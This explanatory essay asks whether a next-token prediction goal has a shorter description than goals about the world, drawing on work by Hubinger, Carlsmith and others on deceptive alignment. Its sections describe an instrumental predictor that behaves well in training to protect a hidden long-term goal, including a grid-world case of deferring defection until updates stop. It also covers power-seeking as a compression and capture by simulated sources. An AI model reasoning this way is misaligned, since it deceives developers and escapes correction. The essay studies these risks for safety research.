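# The description length of a next-token prediction goal compared with goals about the world

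## Learned objectives and the bits needed to specify them

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. An algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the network's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the network gives a higher probability to the token that actually came next. Some AI safety researchers think this process could produce a network with a goal of its own. That goal might be accurate prediction, or it might concern the world outside the text, with accurate prediction only a means to it. The field's standard example of a goal about the world is "more paperclips", a crude goal that nobody intends.

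If training tends to produce networks with short descriptions, a goal that takes fewer bits to specify is more likely to be learned, other things being equal. It is hard to tell whether next-token prediction or a goal about the world takes fewer bits, because a good text predictor already contains a lot of knowledge about the world, and a description of either goal can use that knowledge.

### What the training loss leaves open

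Training a text predictor minimises the training loss, which is the cross-entropy averaged over all the tokens. The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gave to that token. Suppose the text so far is "The kettle is on the" and the next token is "stove". If the network gave "stove" a probability of 1/4, its loss on that token is −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. At a probability of 1/2 the loss would be 1 bit, and at 1/100 about 6.6 bits. The average loss is lowest when the network gives each token the probability with which it actually follows the preceding text, so overconfidence and excess caution both increase the loss.

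This score depends only on the network's outputs. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for, if it optimises for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle because people searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself runs no search and has no goal. The paper calls a system an "optimiser" only if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. A low loss doesn't show whether a trained network is an optimiser in this sense or is more like the cap, with a large collection of habits that happen to work and no internal search.

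If the network does have an objective, a low loss doesn't show which one. In Hubinger and colleagues' simplest case, an agent learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same score until a maze contains a blue door. In a harder example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the reward depends on the lamp. An agent that maximises button presses and an agent that maximises lamp light will both press the button as often as they can. The timing of the reward does distinguish the two objectives, because it arrives with the light rather than the press, but training selects on behaviour, and the two agents behave identically. In the paper's notation, training picks the weights θ that maximise the expected value of O_base(π_θ), where π_θ is the behaviour that best serves the network's own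 objective, O_mesa. The learned objective affects this value only through π_θ, so any two objectives that lead to the same behaviour get the same score.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) lists several things a trained language model might be, including a loose collection of heuristics, a simulator that picks humans to imitate, an agent that minimises its own cross-entropy, and a deceptive agent seeking power. It argues that an agent with a goal other than prediction must either lose accuracy by acting on that goal or predict well instrumentally, to stay in the training process. Only the instrumental predictor can match the loss of a network that has prediction as its goal. Something other than the loss must therefore determine which of the two training produces, and the candidate considered here is a preference for short descriptions.

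### Description length and the simplicity prior

The description length of an object is the number of bits in its shortest specification in some chosen language. Grünwald (2004), in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, illustrates this with strings of 10,000 bits. One string is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. Another is a record of fair coin tosses, and almost certainly no program much shorter than the string can print it. When the language is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest program is the string's Kolmogorov complexity, usually written K.

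The choice of description language matters little for long strings, but it can change which of two goals counts as simpler. According to the invariance theorem, the lengths of the shortest programs for a string in any two general-purpose languages differ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on the string. This constant is negligible for a long enough string. But a goal may take only a few dozen bits once the relevant concepts are available, so a constant of a few hundred bits could reverse any ranking. One could design a language in which "paperclip" is a single symbol, for example. Grünwald makes a similar point about small samples, where the answer can depend on arbitrary details of syntax. He also notes that no program can compute the length of the shortest program for every string. For a neural network, the relevant language is presumably whatever its architecture and training make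 easy to represent, and nobody has written that language down. Any bit count for a goal is therefore an estimate that depends on the chosen language.

Specifying the goal "more paperclips" from scratch takes a very long description, which must define matter, wire and which bent pieces of wire count. A network that models the world well already contains most of this information. The useful measure is therefore the conditional description length, K(goal | world model), which is the number of extra bits needed to specify the goal given the world model. Hubinger and colleagues adopt roughly this measure in their 2023 paper, reasoning that any network with a low loss needs a good world model whatever its goal.

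If a world model held about a million concepts with labels of equal length, naming one of them would take 20 bits, because 2²⁰ is slightly more than a million. A short reference like this, which picks out something the model already represents and makes it the goal, is called a pointer. Real networks don't have a numbered list of concepts, so the 20-bit figure only illustrates the scale.

A simplicity prior turns these lengths into odds. In its standard form it gives a model with a description of L bits a weight of 2^(−L), so each extra bit halves the weight. A difference of 10 bits is a factor of 1,024, and 20 bits is a factor of about a million. The result behind this rule is Kraft's inequality, which *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) restates. In any code where no codeword is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−length) add up to at most 1,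 so they behave like probabilities. Conversely, any probability distribution defines a code whose lengths are minus the log probabilities, optimal to within one bit. Counting strings also gives a halving per bit. If a goal fixes k bits of an N-bit string and leaves the others free, 2^(N−k) strings encode that goal, and every further bit it fixes cuts the number in half. Whether gradient descent follows any such rule is contested.

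The simplicity prior has to share the decision with the loss, and the two-part code puts them on one scale. The best hypothesis H for data D is the one that minimises

L(H) + L(D | H),

where L(H) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and L(D | H) is the number that describe the data with the hypothesis's help. Grünwald explains that for hypotheses which assign probabilities there is only one reasonable choice for the data part, −log P(D | H). For a text predictor that is the cross-entropy summed over the whole corpus. So the total is the bits for the network plus its training loss, and between two networks with exactly the same loss, 10 bits in the description of the goal settle the matter.

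Under the same formula, an advantage of one billionth of a bit per token adds up to 1,000 bits over a corpus of a trillion tokens (again a toy figure). If an instrumental predictor's other goal made even a very small share of its predictions worse, that would add more bits to the encoding of the data than a shorter goal could plausibly save. The length of the goal therefore matters only among networks whose predictions are practically indistinguishable.

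The weak point is measuring the description length of the network itself. Grünwald warns that the same hypothesis can be long under one code and short under another. Yang and colleagues add that neural network weights have to be rounded to some precision, and the choice of precision changes the trade-off. They also say it is debated whether Occam-style reasoning still holds for networks with far more weights than they need. Their own method avoids the need to encode the weights. The sender encodes each batch of labels using a network trained on the earlier batches, and the receiver repeats the training, so the sender never transmits the weights. This is convenient for measuring a whole network, but it doesn't give a separate description length for the goal.

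### Three ways to end up with the same behaviour

Evan Hubinger, a co-author of both the 2019 and the 2023 paper, brought description length to bear on goals in the transcript of a talk, which he posted as evhub (2022), in *How likely is deceptive alignment?*. He treats a network as having three parts: a world model, an optimisation procedure that finds outputs which serve a goal, and the objective it serves. As a sum,

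K(network) ≈ K(world model) + K(optimisation procedure) + K(objective | world model).

Every network that succeeds at a demanding task needs a world model and an optimisation procedure for getting from a goal to an output. evhub therefore assumes that each takes about the same number of bits in every network, which leaves only the objective's bits to compare. He offers this division as a concrete picture and expects its conclusions to generalise, though he doesn't claim that real networks will divide so neatly. He applies it to a scenario in which training reliably arrives at the simplest network that fits, whatever route it takes, and he assumes training so thorough that every surviving network fully understands what the training rewards.

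evhub illustrates his candidates with an analogy he credits to Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, in which the Christian God looks for humans who follow the Bible. Jesus Christ follows it because he wants exactly what God wants. The corresponding network, which evhub calls internally aligned, has the whole training goal written into its weights. Specifying its objective therefore takes as many bits as specifying the training goal.

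A "corrigibly aligned" network has a pointer to the place in its world model that represents the training goal. It resembles Martin Luther, who wants to do what the Bible says and so studies it. A pointer usually takes fewer bits than spelling the goal out, but it has to pick out the right thing in every situation that training covers, and making it more reliable takes more bits. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a very short pointer to its mother, but the pointer fails if it sees a human first. evhub is more critical of pointers here than the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues, which mainly stressed the bits that a pointer saves by letting the network read parts of the goal from its surroundings.

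An instrumental predictor, which the literature calls deceptively aligned, has an outcome goal, such as making paperclips over the long term, and predicts well so that training will leave that goal alone. It is like Blaise Pascal, who obeys the Bible to avoid hell but would rather do mathematics. Hubinger and colleagues illustrated the incentive in 2019 with a small grid world. An agent runs five episodes. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its own objective is to reach corner B as often as possible. Its weights can change only after the first two episodes. If it heads for B in the first episode, training rewrites its objective and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two episodes and then to B, it reaches B three times.

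### Bits in the weights, facts at run time

According to evhub, the instrumental predictor needs more computation than the other networks but not a longer description. He was answering an audience member who objected that it looks like the most complicated of them, since it has a goal of its own and must also model the training process and plan around it. Description length counts what the weights store, but not the activations, the temporary values that a network computes while it processes an input. If the weights contain a world model, a planner and the goal "paperclips", the network can derive "predict the next token accurately for now" each time it runs, so the weights don't have to store it.

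Grünwald's tutorial illustrates the same saving with a short program that can print any number of digits of π. Printing more digits takes more running time but not a longer program. In Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 version, a network has to output the path through one long maze. Storing a route through a thousand left-or-right junctions takes up to 1,000 bits, and a longer maze takes more. A general search procedure has a fixed length, whatever the maze's length, and also solves other mazes.

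The instrumental predictor has to rederive the training goal from its own goal, and evhub concedes that this extra computation makes it slower. How much slower is unclear, but on hard tasks the overhead may be small compared with the work of solving the task, as the 2019 paper noted.

Robert Kirk, commenting on evhub's post, objected instead to how the description lengths were counted. To perform well in training, the instrumental predictor must have a full specification of the training goal inside its world model, in a form its planner can refer to. If this makes its world model larger than those of the other networks, the world models don't cancel in the comparison. If it doesn't, the other networks have the same specification available and can make it their goal with a reference about as short as "paperclips". This objection seems right about the written-in goal, since writing it in would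 store the same thing twice. It is less decisive against the pointer, because a fixed pointer still has to single out the right item among several near-equivalents, while the instrumental predictor can work out afresh which of them the training rewards.

evhub's own conclusion is that the written-in goal and the pointer both get more expensive as the training goal gets more complex, whereas the price of the outcome goal stays "essentially fixed". Some invented numbers show how this plays out. Let the outcome goal cost 30 bits. If the training goal is something like satisfying human preferences, and costs 5,000 bits to write out or 200 to point to, the outcome goal wins by 170 bits. If the training goal costs 25 bits to write out, the outcome goal loses by 5, which under the simplicity prior is a factor of 32 against it.

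He didn't claim to know how large the real gap is. He suggested that a modest change such as ensembling (training several networks and combining them) might overcome a 10-bit disadvantage for the well-behaved networks, while a 10,000-bit disadvantage might require rebuilding the training process. For almost any training setup, he said, he would be surprised by a gap of only a bit or two in either direction. The direction of the gap depends on how complex the training goal is, and Hubinger and colleagues argued a few months later that next-token prediction is a simple enough goal to be an exception.

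## The argument that a prediction goal is nearly free

The instrumental predictor loses its advantage in description length if the training goal is about as short as an outcome goal. Hubinger and colleagues (2023) argue that next-token prediction is this short.

Hubinger and colleagues compare only the bits that each goal adds to the world model, and they point out that text is hard to predict mostly because the world is hard to model. For example, to give good probabilities for the next move in the written record of a chess game, a network needs to know the rules of chess and roughly how strong the players are. A network that predicted well only as a means to making paperclips would need the same knowledge about the world. Subtracting this knowledge leaves only the instruction to minimise cross-entropy, which they think "should be almost trivial to encode". They conclude that the complexity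 of the prediction goal is "competitive with the simplest possible long-term goals".

The paper claims rough parity but doesn't give a bit count. It also concedes that predictors could still be the more complex networks, because they have to store something about the prediction goal. A ten-bit difference would be tiny compared with a world model but would still matter under the simplicity prior.

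The argument is also meant to work if training doesn't always find the simplest network. In a second scenario from evhub's talk, the final network depends on the route that training takes. Early on, the network picks up proxies, which are rough stand-ins for the training goal. For example, if the coin in a video game is always at the right-hand edge of the screen, an agent learns to go right. If the real goal is complicated, the network may come to understand its training process while its proxies are still wrong. Turning a proxy into a long-term goal then improves the score immediately, because the network does what training rewards in order to protect that goal. If the real goal is simple, the proxies could become correct before this point, and deception wouldn't improve the score. evhub suggested that "just predict the world" might be simple enough, though he added that prediction can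 still be quite complex.

### Nine candidate structures

Hubinger and colleagues list nine things that a language model might be internally. They keep only those that could describe a network able to perform cognitive tasks at or above human level, which removes four:

- **A loose collection of heuristics.** They think that predicting agents such as humans should require some degree of optimisation.
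- **A model of token transitions.** A capable network has to predict the world that produces the text, and they don't think a model of the tokens alone could do this.
- **A simulator that picks from a repertoire of humans.** This has a similar problem, since what people write depends heavily on their surroundings, and a simulated author without an environment isn't well defined.
- **An agent that optimises a proxy such as correct grammar.** They find this plausible early in training, but expect the proxy to do worse than real prediction eventually, so that further training removes it.

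The first exclusion looks the least secure. Earlier in the same paper, Hubinger and colleagues accept that some versions of the heuristics picture are still plausible if they account for mechanisms as complex as induction heads (circuits that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it). A network could also do a lot of internal search to model people who plan, and still have no single goal of its own. There would then be no goal whose description length could be measured, and the comparison wouldn't favour either side.

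They describe the other five by two features. The first is what the network tracks in the world, which they call its "camera". For a text predictor, the camera is the data-source rule, which covers everything between the world and the tokens, including what people post online, how developers scrape and filter it, and how software cuts it into tokens. For a network with an outcome goal, the camera is whatever measures success, such as a count of paperclips. The second feature is how the network gets from its expectations about the camera to an output.

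| Structure | What it tracks | How it chooses an output |
|---|---|---|
| Agent minimising its cross-entropy | Which data are in the training set, given that it is in training | Picks the output with the lowest cross-entropy against the data it expects |
| Agent maximising long-run accuracy | Prompts over a long period, with their correct continuations | Picks the policy with the best total accuracy over the period |
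| Deceptive agent | Its own objective, such as the number of paperclips | Picks the output that leads to the best result for that objective |
| General inductor | Many hypotheses about the source of its data, possibly every computable one | Averages their predictions, weighted by how likely each hypothesis is |
| Predictive model with a fixed physical source | Something like "whatever appears on these websites from 2015 to 2022" | Outputs what it expects that source to show next |

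The agent that maximises long-run accuracy nearly has an outcome goal. It might predict badly now to make later text easier to predict, and Hubinger and colleagues say it might even be deceptive. The claim that a prediction goal takes little description therefore concerns a goal of predicting the current token well, without regard to later ones. Hubinger and colleagues are quite uncertain which of the last two rows real predictors would resemble, and they expect only interpretability work (studying what a network computes internally) to settle it.

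This split corresponds closely to evhub's three-part sum. The "camera" replaces the objective, the output step replaces the optimisation procedure, and the world model drops out as before. Hubinger and colleagues expect output steps to differ relatively little, so they think the result depends mainly on the "cameras". They also have reservations about how short the description of a predictor's data-source rule is.

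### How little the output step differs

The following pseudocode illustrates the point about output steps. In it, `q` is a candidate output, which is a set of probabilities for the next token. Both kinds of network can use the same search.

```
search(score):
    return the output q with the highest score(q)

predictor that scores its outputs:
    p = world_model.next_token_probabilities(text)
    search( score(q) = sum over tokens t of p[t] * log q[t] )

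outcome maximiser:
    search( score(q) = world_model.expected_paperclips(if output is q) )

predictor with only an output rule:
    return world_model.next_token_probabilities(text)
```

The first predictor and the outcome maximiser differ only in the score they pass to the search. The predictor's score is the negative cross-entropy between its expectations and its output. The outcome maximiser's score is the expected number of paperclips resulting from each output. During training, the paperclip score favours accurate predictions for the instrumental reasons already described, and the network derives this result inside `expected_paperclips` at run time.

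The last version gives the same output as the first. Cross-entropy is lowest when `q` equals `p`, so a network that already has `p` can output it with no search over outputs and no formula for the score. Such a network has a prediction goal only in a loose sense, because nothing in it represents accuracy or error. The "goal" is a connection from the world model's expectations to the output. The last two rows of the table are predictors of this kind.

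This can noticeably change the description length. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a reference to any quantity the world model can compute takes 20 bits, and that a basic operation such as a sum, a product or a logarithm takes 5. The outcome maximiser needs one reference, to expected paperclips, so it takes 20 bits. The predictor that scores its outputs needs one reference and three operations, or 35 bits, which makes it about 33,000 times less likely under the simplicity prior. The predictor with only an output rule needs just the reference, so it also takes 20 bits, and it saves the bits needed to connect a search to the output. The example favours the outcome goal by assuming that one reference specifies it completely. But it shows that the cross-entropy formula, though short, could decide a close comparison, and that a predictor doesn't need to store it.

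Hubinger and colleagues don't claim this extra saving. They expect any competent predictor to need some internal optimisation anyway, to decide which parts of the world to model in detail. Someone who wants to predict tomorrow's posts on an internet forum can't model the whole world equally closely. A network that predicts people also needs some way to represent long-term planning. So the search stays in the weights, and the saving is limited to its connection to the output. They also worry that gradient descent could repurpose this machinery and make the network itself pursue long-term goals.

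### Why "satisfy human preferences" stays long

Hubinger and colleagues contrast prediction with the goal "satisfy human preferences", which they think takes many bits to specify even given a perfect world model, because it has to include some ground truth for computing human preferences from base facts about reality. A perfect world model would contain everything that people have chosen, said and later regretted, but the goal would still have to specify whose preferences count, whether it means people's current preferences or the ones they would have after reflection, and what to do when preferences conflict.

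Even a pointer to human preferences in the world model could take many bits to specify. A deceptive network does not need these bits because it computes at run time which words will make its human overseers press the reward button.

A prediction goal leaves less to specify than a goal about the world, at least during training. Exactly one token came next at each point in the corpus, and a standard formula turns the network's probabilities into a loss. Different interpretations of "the next token" give the same score until the network encounters a situation where they imply different answers.

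### Reward on the current episode

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith isn't convinced that prediction is special in this way. In his report *Scheming AIs* (2023), he says he feels confused about why Hubinger considers next-token prediction error importantly simpler than "reward-on-the-episode", the goal of getting a good score from training on the current task or stretch of text. That goal usually comes up in discussions of reinforcement learning, which rewards a network for the results of its actions.

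For the first structure in the table, I think the honest answer is that there may be no difference.

The agent that minimises its cross-entropy tracks the training data on the assumption that it is in training. If "reward" covers any feedback signal, the reward during pre-training (when a network learns to predict text) is a low cross-entropy, and this agent is already seeking reward on the episode. Hubinger and colleagues classify it as a variant of a "sycophantic reward maximizer".

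The predictor with only an output rule doesn't need to refer to reward, error or training. A network trained by reinforcement learning usually can't work this way. Its world model may predict what each action would lead to, but the network still needs a way to score the actions in order to choose between them. Prediction can therefore have a shorter description than reward-seeking, because the predictor doesn't have to choose between actions. This doesn't show that "prediction error" is a simpler concept than "reward".

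Carlsmith's question also doesn't imply that the prediction goal needs a longer description. If the two goals have descriptions of about the same length, then reward on the episode has a short description too, and the description-length case for scheming gets weaker in reinforcement learning as well. He notes that in any case a training goal can be much simpler than human values, for example "get gold coins on the episode".

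Hubinger's earlier remarks count against this argument. When an audience member at the 2022 talk asked whether the reward signal would be easy to point to, he replied that it might be, but that it is "usually quite complex to specify in terms of the agent's environment". A network could take the signal to be the mathematical value of the reward function or the state of certain transistors, among other things. He expected the simplest target to be something directly in the network's ontology (the concepts it uses to represent the world), and suggested it would have more to do with humans. Cross-entropy is also a training signal, so it isn't obvious why it should be almost trivial to encode.

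The two statements are compatible if the goal with the short description is to output what the world model expects, and the goal with the long description is to affect a particular signal in the world. Tokens are what a text predictor reads and outputs, so the next token is about as direct a target as it could have. A network whose goal was a low recorded loss would have to single out that record from the alternatives, just as a reward-seeker would. The 2022 remark therefore counts against the first structure in the table but not against the last two, and "minimise cross-entropy" is a slightly misleading name for the version that adds almost no description length. Even for the first structure, the added length could be small, since evhub also said that language models learn a lot about training processes from having to predict machine learning papers.

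### Hubinger's probabilities, 2022 to 2025

In a comment under the 2022 talk, evhub gave rough numbers for the difference between language modelling and reinforcement learning. He said they were "off the top of my head" and asked readers not to take them too seriously.

| Condition | Language modelling | Reinforcement learning in complex environments |
|---|---|---|
| Developers keep scaling it up indefinitely | about 70% that deceptive alignment eventually appears | about 90% |
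| It is the first path to transformative AI | about 30% that there will be deceptively aligned models of this kind | about 80% |

The 30% figure excludes cases where the network merely predicts a deceptive character. The gap between 30% and 80% fits the view that prediction is an unusually safe thing to train on. The 70% figure is harder to reconcile with the claim that a prediction goal adds almost no description length, because it means he expected even pure language modelling to produce deception if developers scaled it far enough.

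Hubinger and colleagues were more optimistic in the 2023 paper. They thought it plausible that training predictors wouldn't lead to deception, but allowed that a deceptive network might still be the simpler one for gradient descent to find. Hubinger was more confident by November 2025, when he wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, that a purely predictive loss should produce a predictor rather than an agent "even in the limit". He also lowered his estimate of the chance of catastrophic misalignment from scaling up pre-training alone, which had been 5–10% at the start of 2024, to 1–5%. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 2022 ones, which are for deception appearing at all rather than for a catastrophe. His main worry was still reinforcement learning on tasks that involve influencing the world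 over long periods, for which his 2024 estimate was 20–25%.

He thinks the 2023 argument is well supported by how pre-trained models have behaved as they have grown. That behavior is some evidence for the argument's conclusion, but much weaker evidence that the prediction goal has a short description. Good predictions alone can't rule out an instrumental predictor, and if pre-trained networks are just predictors, the goal's short description may not be the reason.

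Hubinger and colleagues had given two other reasons to expect the same result. Deception requires caring about something in the long term, which pre-training doesn't directly reward. Pre-training also does little to encourage situational awareness, meaning a network's understanding that it is a network in training. They didn't expect this second protection to last forever, because situational awareness eventually helps with prediction, for instance when the text is about AI systems. In a comment on their post of the argument, Jacob Pfau doubted that the benefit was so small and expected it to grow as developers filter their training data more strictly. Hubinger replied that situational awareness does matter in pre-training, but less than in most other settings, and that it could improve predictions by, for example, helping a network model how developers select the data.

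## What the words "next token" could refer to

In the pseudocode for the shortest predictor, the whole goal was one reference, to a quantity named `next_token_probabilities`. That name is ambiguous, because a good world model predicts many streams of text, including newspapers, private letters, training corpora and chatbot prompts, and each stream has its own next token. During training the ambiguity doesn't matter, because the next token on the web page is also the next one in the corpus file and the one that the training machine scores. Outside training, these can be different tokens.

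### Four targets that agree in training

The most literal target is the recorded loss. As with a reward signal, a description of this goal has to specify the machine, the training run and which of several stored numbers it refers to. That number could be the loss on one token, the average over a batch or the total after any penalty terms, and each may exist both as a value in memory and as a line in a log.

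The cross-entropy-minimising agent of Hubinger and colleagues instead targets the contents of the training set and assumes that it is in training. It needs this assumption because the text a network receives in deployment doesn't come from any training set. Its goal therefore has to identify the network's own training set and include the assumption that the current text comes from it.

If a goal refers to a physical source, such as certain websites in certain years, its description has to specify the sites, the dates and the steps between a web page and the corpus. It doesn't mention the network.

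The general inductor locates nothing in advance. The data shift the weight among its hypotheses. If hypothesis h has a description of L(h) bits, then under the simplicity prior its weight after data D is proportional to

2^(−L(h)) × P(D | h),

and the prediction for the next token is the average of the hypotheses' predictions under these weights. Theorists call the idealised version, which includes every computable hypothesis, Solomonoff induction.

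### A newspaper page from 2027

Suppose a training corpus ends in December 2024. In deployment, a user pastes in the front page of a small-town newspaper dated 12 March 2027. It has the weather, the football results and passing references to local events of 2025 and 2026, and it breaks off at "The voters have chosen as their next mayor". The current mayor is called Ortega, and no training set contains the election result.

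Training does teach a network how to treat such dates, because any text in the corpus with a 2027 date was a story, a forecast or a misprint. The network lowers its loss by treating the text as one of these, whichever of the four targets it has. A network with fixed weights also gives the same output for the same input wherever it runs. The four targets can therefore lead to different predictions only on an input unlike the training texts. This page is plausibly such an input, since few people writing before 2025 would have invented a full front page of dull news.

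Different meanings of "next token" can lead to different predictions. Suppose the world model gives "Ortega" a probability of 60% if the page is real and from 2027, 5% if somebody made it up before the corpus ended, and 20% if the text is a prompt and the next token is whatever its writer would type next.

| Target | How it applies to the page | Probability of "Ortega" |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded loss | No program computes a loss in deployment | No preference |
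| Training set, given training | 90% an invented page, 10% a page from a later round of training | 10.5% |
| Physical source, with the end date | An invented page | 5% |
| Physical source, without an end date | A real page | 60% |
| General inductor | 50% a real page, 30% invented, 20% a prompt | 35.5% |

The "no preference" in the top row holds only if the network is certain that it is no longer in training. If it assigns even a 1% probability to still being in training, it would predict as it would in training, because every output scores the same in the other 99% of cases. The exception would be an output that could change the recorded number, for instance by persuading somebody to edit it.

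Hubinger and colleagues describe the later round of training in the second row. Developers might train a model on data up to 2021 and then fine-tune it (train it further on a smaller dataset) on text from 2022, so a network that aims at its training set has some reason to expect text newer than the original corpus. They also discuss the prompt hypothesis, under which a network that took an unlikely text for a prompt might continue it with whatever a person would add to make the prompt longer. That continuation would be useless to the user, but they think developers will have to solve this problem anyway to sell the product.

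The physical source has two rows because changing only the end date takes the answer from 5% to 60%. The corpus doesn't determine whether that date is part of the target or just the day the scraper stopped.

Hubinger and colleagues tried to find out which target best fits existing models. They gave excerpts from newspaper articles to text-davinci-002, a model in OpenAI's GPT-3.5 family, and asked it whether the excerpts were authentic. The model often rejected articles dated after 2022 that it had accepted with an earlier date, as one would expect if its target had an end date. But it might reject an article dated 2050 and accept the same one dated 2100. It also accepted a report on midterm elections dated to years without any, and a report of snow in New York in July. Hubinger and colleagues only "weakly believe" that GPT-3.5 treats text about the future as fiction. The test was informal,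 OpenAI had already fine-tuned the model to follow instructions, and a model's judgment of an article may not match how it would continue the article.

### Knowing the source and extending it

Hubinger and colleagues raise the choice between these targets as a reservation about their own argument. How somebody collected the data is a fact about the world, so it belongs to the world model and adds nothing to the conditional description length. But facts about past collection don't determine what counts as the source in a new case. Several data streams may fit the text equally well, or a prompt may describe a world with no people left to collect or curate anything. To make predictions, a network has to map a state of the world to expected observations, and Hubinger and colleagues argue that it must at least specify enough to pick one of the possible mappings.

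This is right about any particular extension, such as the one the developers would have chosen. It's less clear that a predictor needs a longer description just to have some extension. A trained network produces an output for every input, whether or not anyone decided what it should be, and training can't penalise a mistake on a case that never comes up. Under a simplicity prior, the network's extension is whichever one follows from the shortest rule that fits the corpus.

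Hubinger and colleagues think the shortest rule is likely to be the general inductor. It stores a procedure for weighing hypotheses but no websites or dates, because it infers the likely source at run time. An instrumental predictor saves bits in the same way by inferring the training goal at run time. This argument is open to doubt because no network can consider every computable hypothesis, and a network that does a fixed amount of computation per token is even more limited. A real network would need an approximation with shortcuts for choosing which hypotheses to try, and those shortcuts would add to its description length.

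### The risk from simulated sources

A computer simulating the world that the corpus describes is one computable process that could have produced the corpus. If the simulation hypothesis gives every token so far the same probability as the ordinary hypothesis about websites and scrapers, then P(D | h) is the same for both, and the ratio of their weights stays equal to the prior ratio, however much data arrives. The two hypotheses can still give the next token different probabilities, because whoever runs a simulation can change it.

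Hubinger and colleagues call the resulting danger "anthropic capture". A general inductor that gave enough weight to the possibility of being in a simulation might predict that the agents running the simulation will suddenly alter the world. A future AI with harmful aims could exploit this by running many simulations of the predictor's situation to influence its predictions.

The weight on simulations could be high from the start, or an unlikely prompt could raise it. Suppose the odds of a simulation start at 1 to 1,000, and a prompt reports that a true random number generator has just produced 20 zeros in a row, which has about a one in a million chance of happening. If the people running a simulation would arrange such a result 1% of the time, the prompt multiplies the odds by about 10,000, making a simulation about ten times as likely as the ordinary source. The page about the mayor is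 too ordinary to raise the odds much. A prompt that claims to show a finished solution to a hard research problem is more worrying, and Hubinger and colleagues would like to use this kind of prompt.

Better prompts don't remove the risk, since anything in a prompt could also appear in a simulation. A network can reach a low loss without the simulation hypothesis, so gradient descent might devote no capacity to it if the network has learned about specific sources. But if the network has learned a general search over explanations, the search will include simulations as a side effect.

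A goal that refers to a physical source avoids the problem. It can leave many details of the collection process open, as long as it covers only physical processes that exist in the world today. A simulated scraper would then count as a different scraper, and what it collected would be irrelevant. But the weights have to encode this restriction, so the safer predictor needs bits that the general inductor does not. Hubinger and colleagues doubt that prompting or ordinary training could make anyone confident of getting the safer predictor.

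### "Whatever gains the most power" as a short rule

The instrumental predictor doesn't need to store how the data source extends, either. When it meets the newspaper page, it can work out which answer would keep its developers satisfied and give that answer, whether it's a forecast or a statement that it can't know. It can do the same in every other awkward case, producing what looks like a long list of sensible decisions about what "next token" means. Hubinger and colleagues worry that "do whatever gets you the most power" might be the best compression of such a list, and that training might favour it for that reason.

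The worry is strongest if training contains many of the awkward cases. A predictor with a physical source then has to store a decision for each kind of case, or a rule that covers them all, while the instrumental predictor derives the decisions from its one goal. If the cases never come up in training, no network has to handle them well, and the instrumental predictor should be compared with the shortest rule that fits the corpus. That rule may be the general inductor, which also derives its source at run time. Comparing the instrumental predictor with a physical-source predictor makes its power-seeking rule look better than comparing it with the general inductor would.

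Specifying the outcome goal's "camera" also takes bits, which at least partly offset the bits the instrumental predictor saves on the data source. Hubinger and colleagues give no numbers for either "camera".

### Collecting the data in a simpler way

If the length of the data-source rule matters, developers could shorten it by changing how they collect data. Hubinger and colleagues propose making data collection as straightforward as possible, so that the intended rule is easier to specify and competes better with a deceptive model's "camera".

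*Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual pipeline for preparing training text, which starts with a huge crawl of the web and removes boilerplate, low-quality pages and near-duplicates. The paper's own experiments use FineWeb-Edu, a public corpus. Its makers had a language model rate 410,000 web pages for educational value from 0 to 5, trained a simple scoring model on the ratings, and kept pages that scored at least 3 after rounding. An exact rule for this source therefore includes another language model's judgments of educational value. A simpler source might be everything in one archive between two dates.

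The filters are there because they improve the models, so removing them would make the models worse. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (Gao, Wettig and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on a heavily filtered corpus did better on average than models trained on the larger collection it was filtered from.

Hubinger and colleagues also suggest splitting the predictor in two without changing the data. The main model would output information about the world, and a separate "camera model" would turn this into the text that the data source would show. This would give the main model a simpler target. The camera model would still have to learn the right rule, but developers could train it separately with a strong preference for fast computation, which might make it hard for the camera model to become a general inductor.

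A more modest measure is to label every training text with its true date and web address. A user could then ask for a page from a named site on a future date, and the network would be less likely to treat the page as fiction. Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to commit publicly to using only genuine labels in training, so that the network has no evidence of false ones. False labels in a prompt would then be harmless, but only if the network's target is the training data. A network that predicts any text resembling its training data might learn from the prompts that labels can be false.

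### What networks do with source labels

Gao and colleagues tested source labels in pre-training, though their aim was faster training rather than safety. They put the domain name of the source website in front of each document for the first 90% of training and left it out for the last 10%. They scored the model only on predicting the document, not the label. A model with 1.6 billion weights, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% across ten tests of knowledge and reasoning. A model trained without labels averaged 55.7% on the same amount of data and needed 240 billion tokens to reach 56.7%. They ran each experiment only once because of the expense, but they give reasons to think the variance is small.

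The trained model also responds to labels in a prompt. On a test of common-sense questions without worked examples, it scored 60.9% with the address of a trivia site in front of the question and 53.6% with the address of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts. Invented addresses helped too, so the network uses an address to predict what kind of text follows even when the site doesn't exist. These results don't distinguish well between the four targets, because a network that predicted only real websites could still infer what a site with a given name would contain.

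In another test, Gao and colleagues replaced each address with a random string, using the same string for every document from the same site. The model did just as well, at 56.7%. The benefit came from learning which documents belong together, and the labels didn't have to refer to any place in the world. The faster training is therefore not evidence that the network represents its source as a set of physical websites.

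Another of their results shows how badly a source rule can extend to unlabelled text. A model that had an address in front of every document in its training averaged only 50.3% on tests without addresses, more than five points below the ordinary model. It had never been trained on unlabelled text, and it did poorly there until the researchers added the unlabelled final stage.

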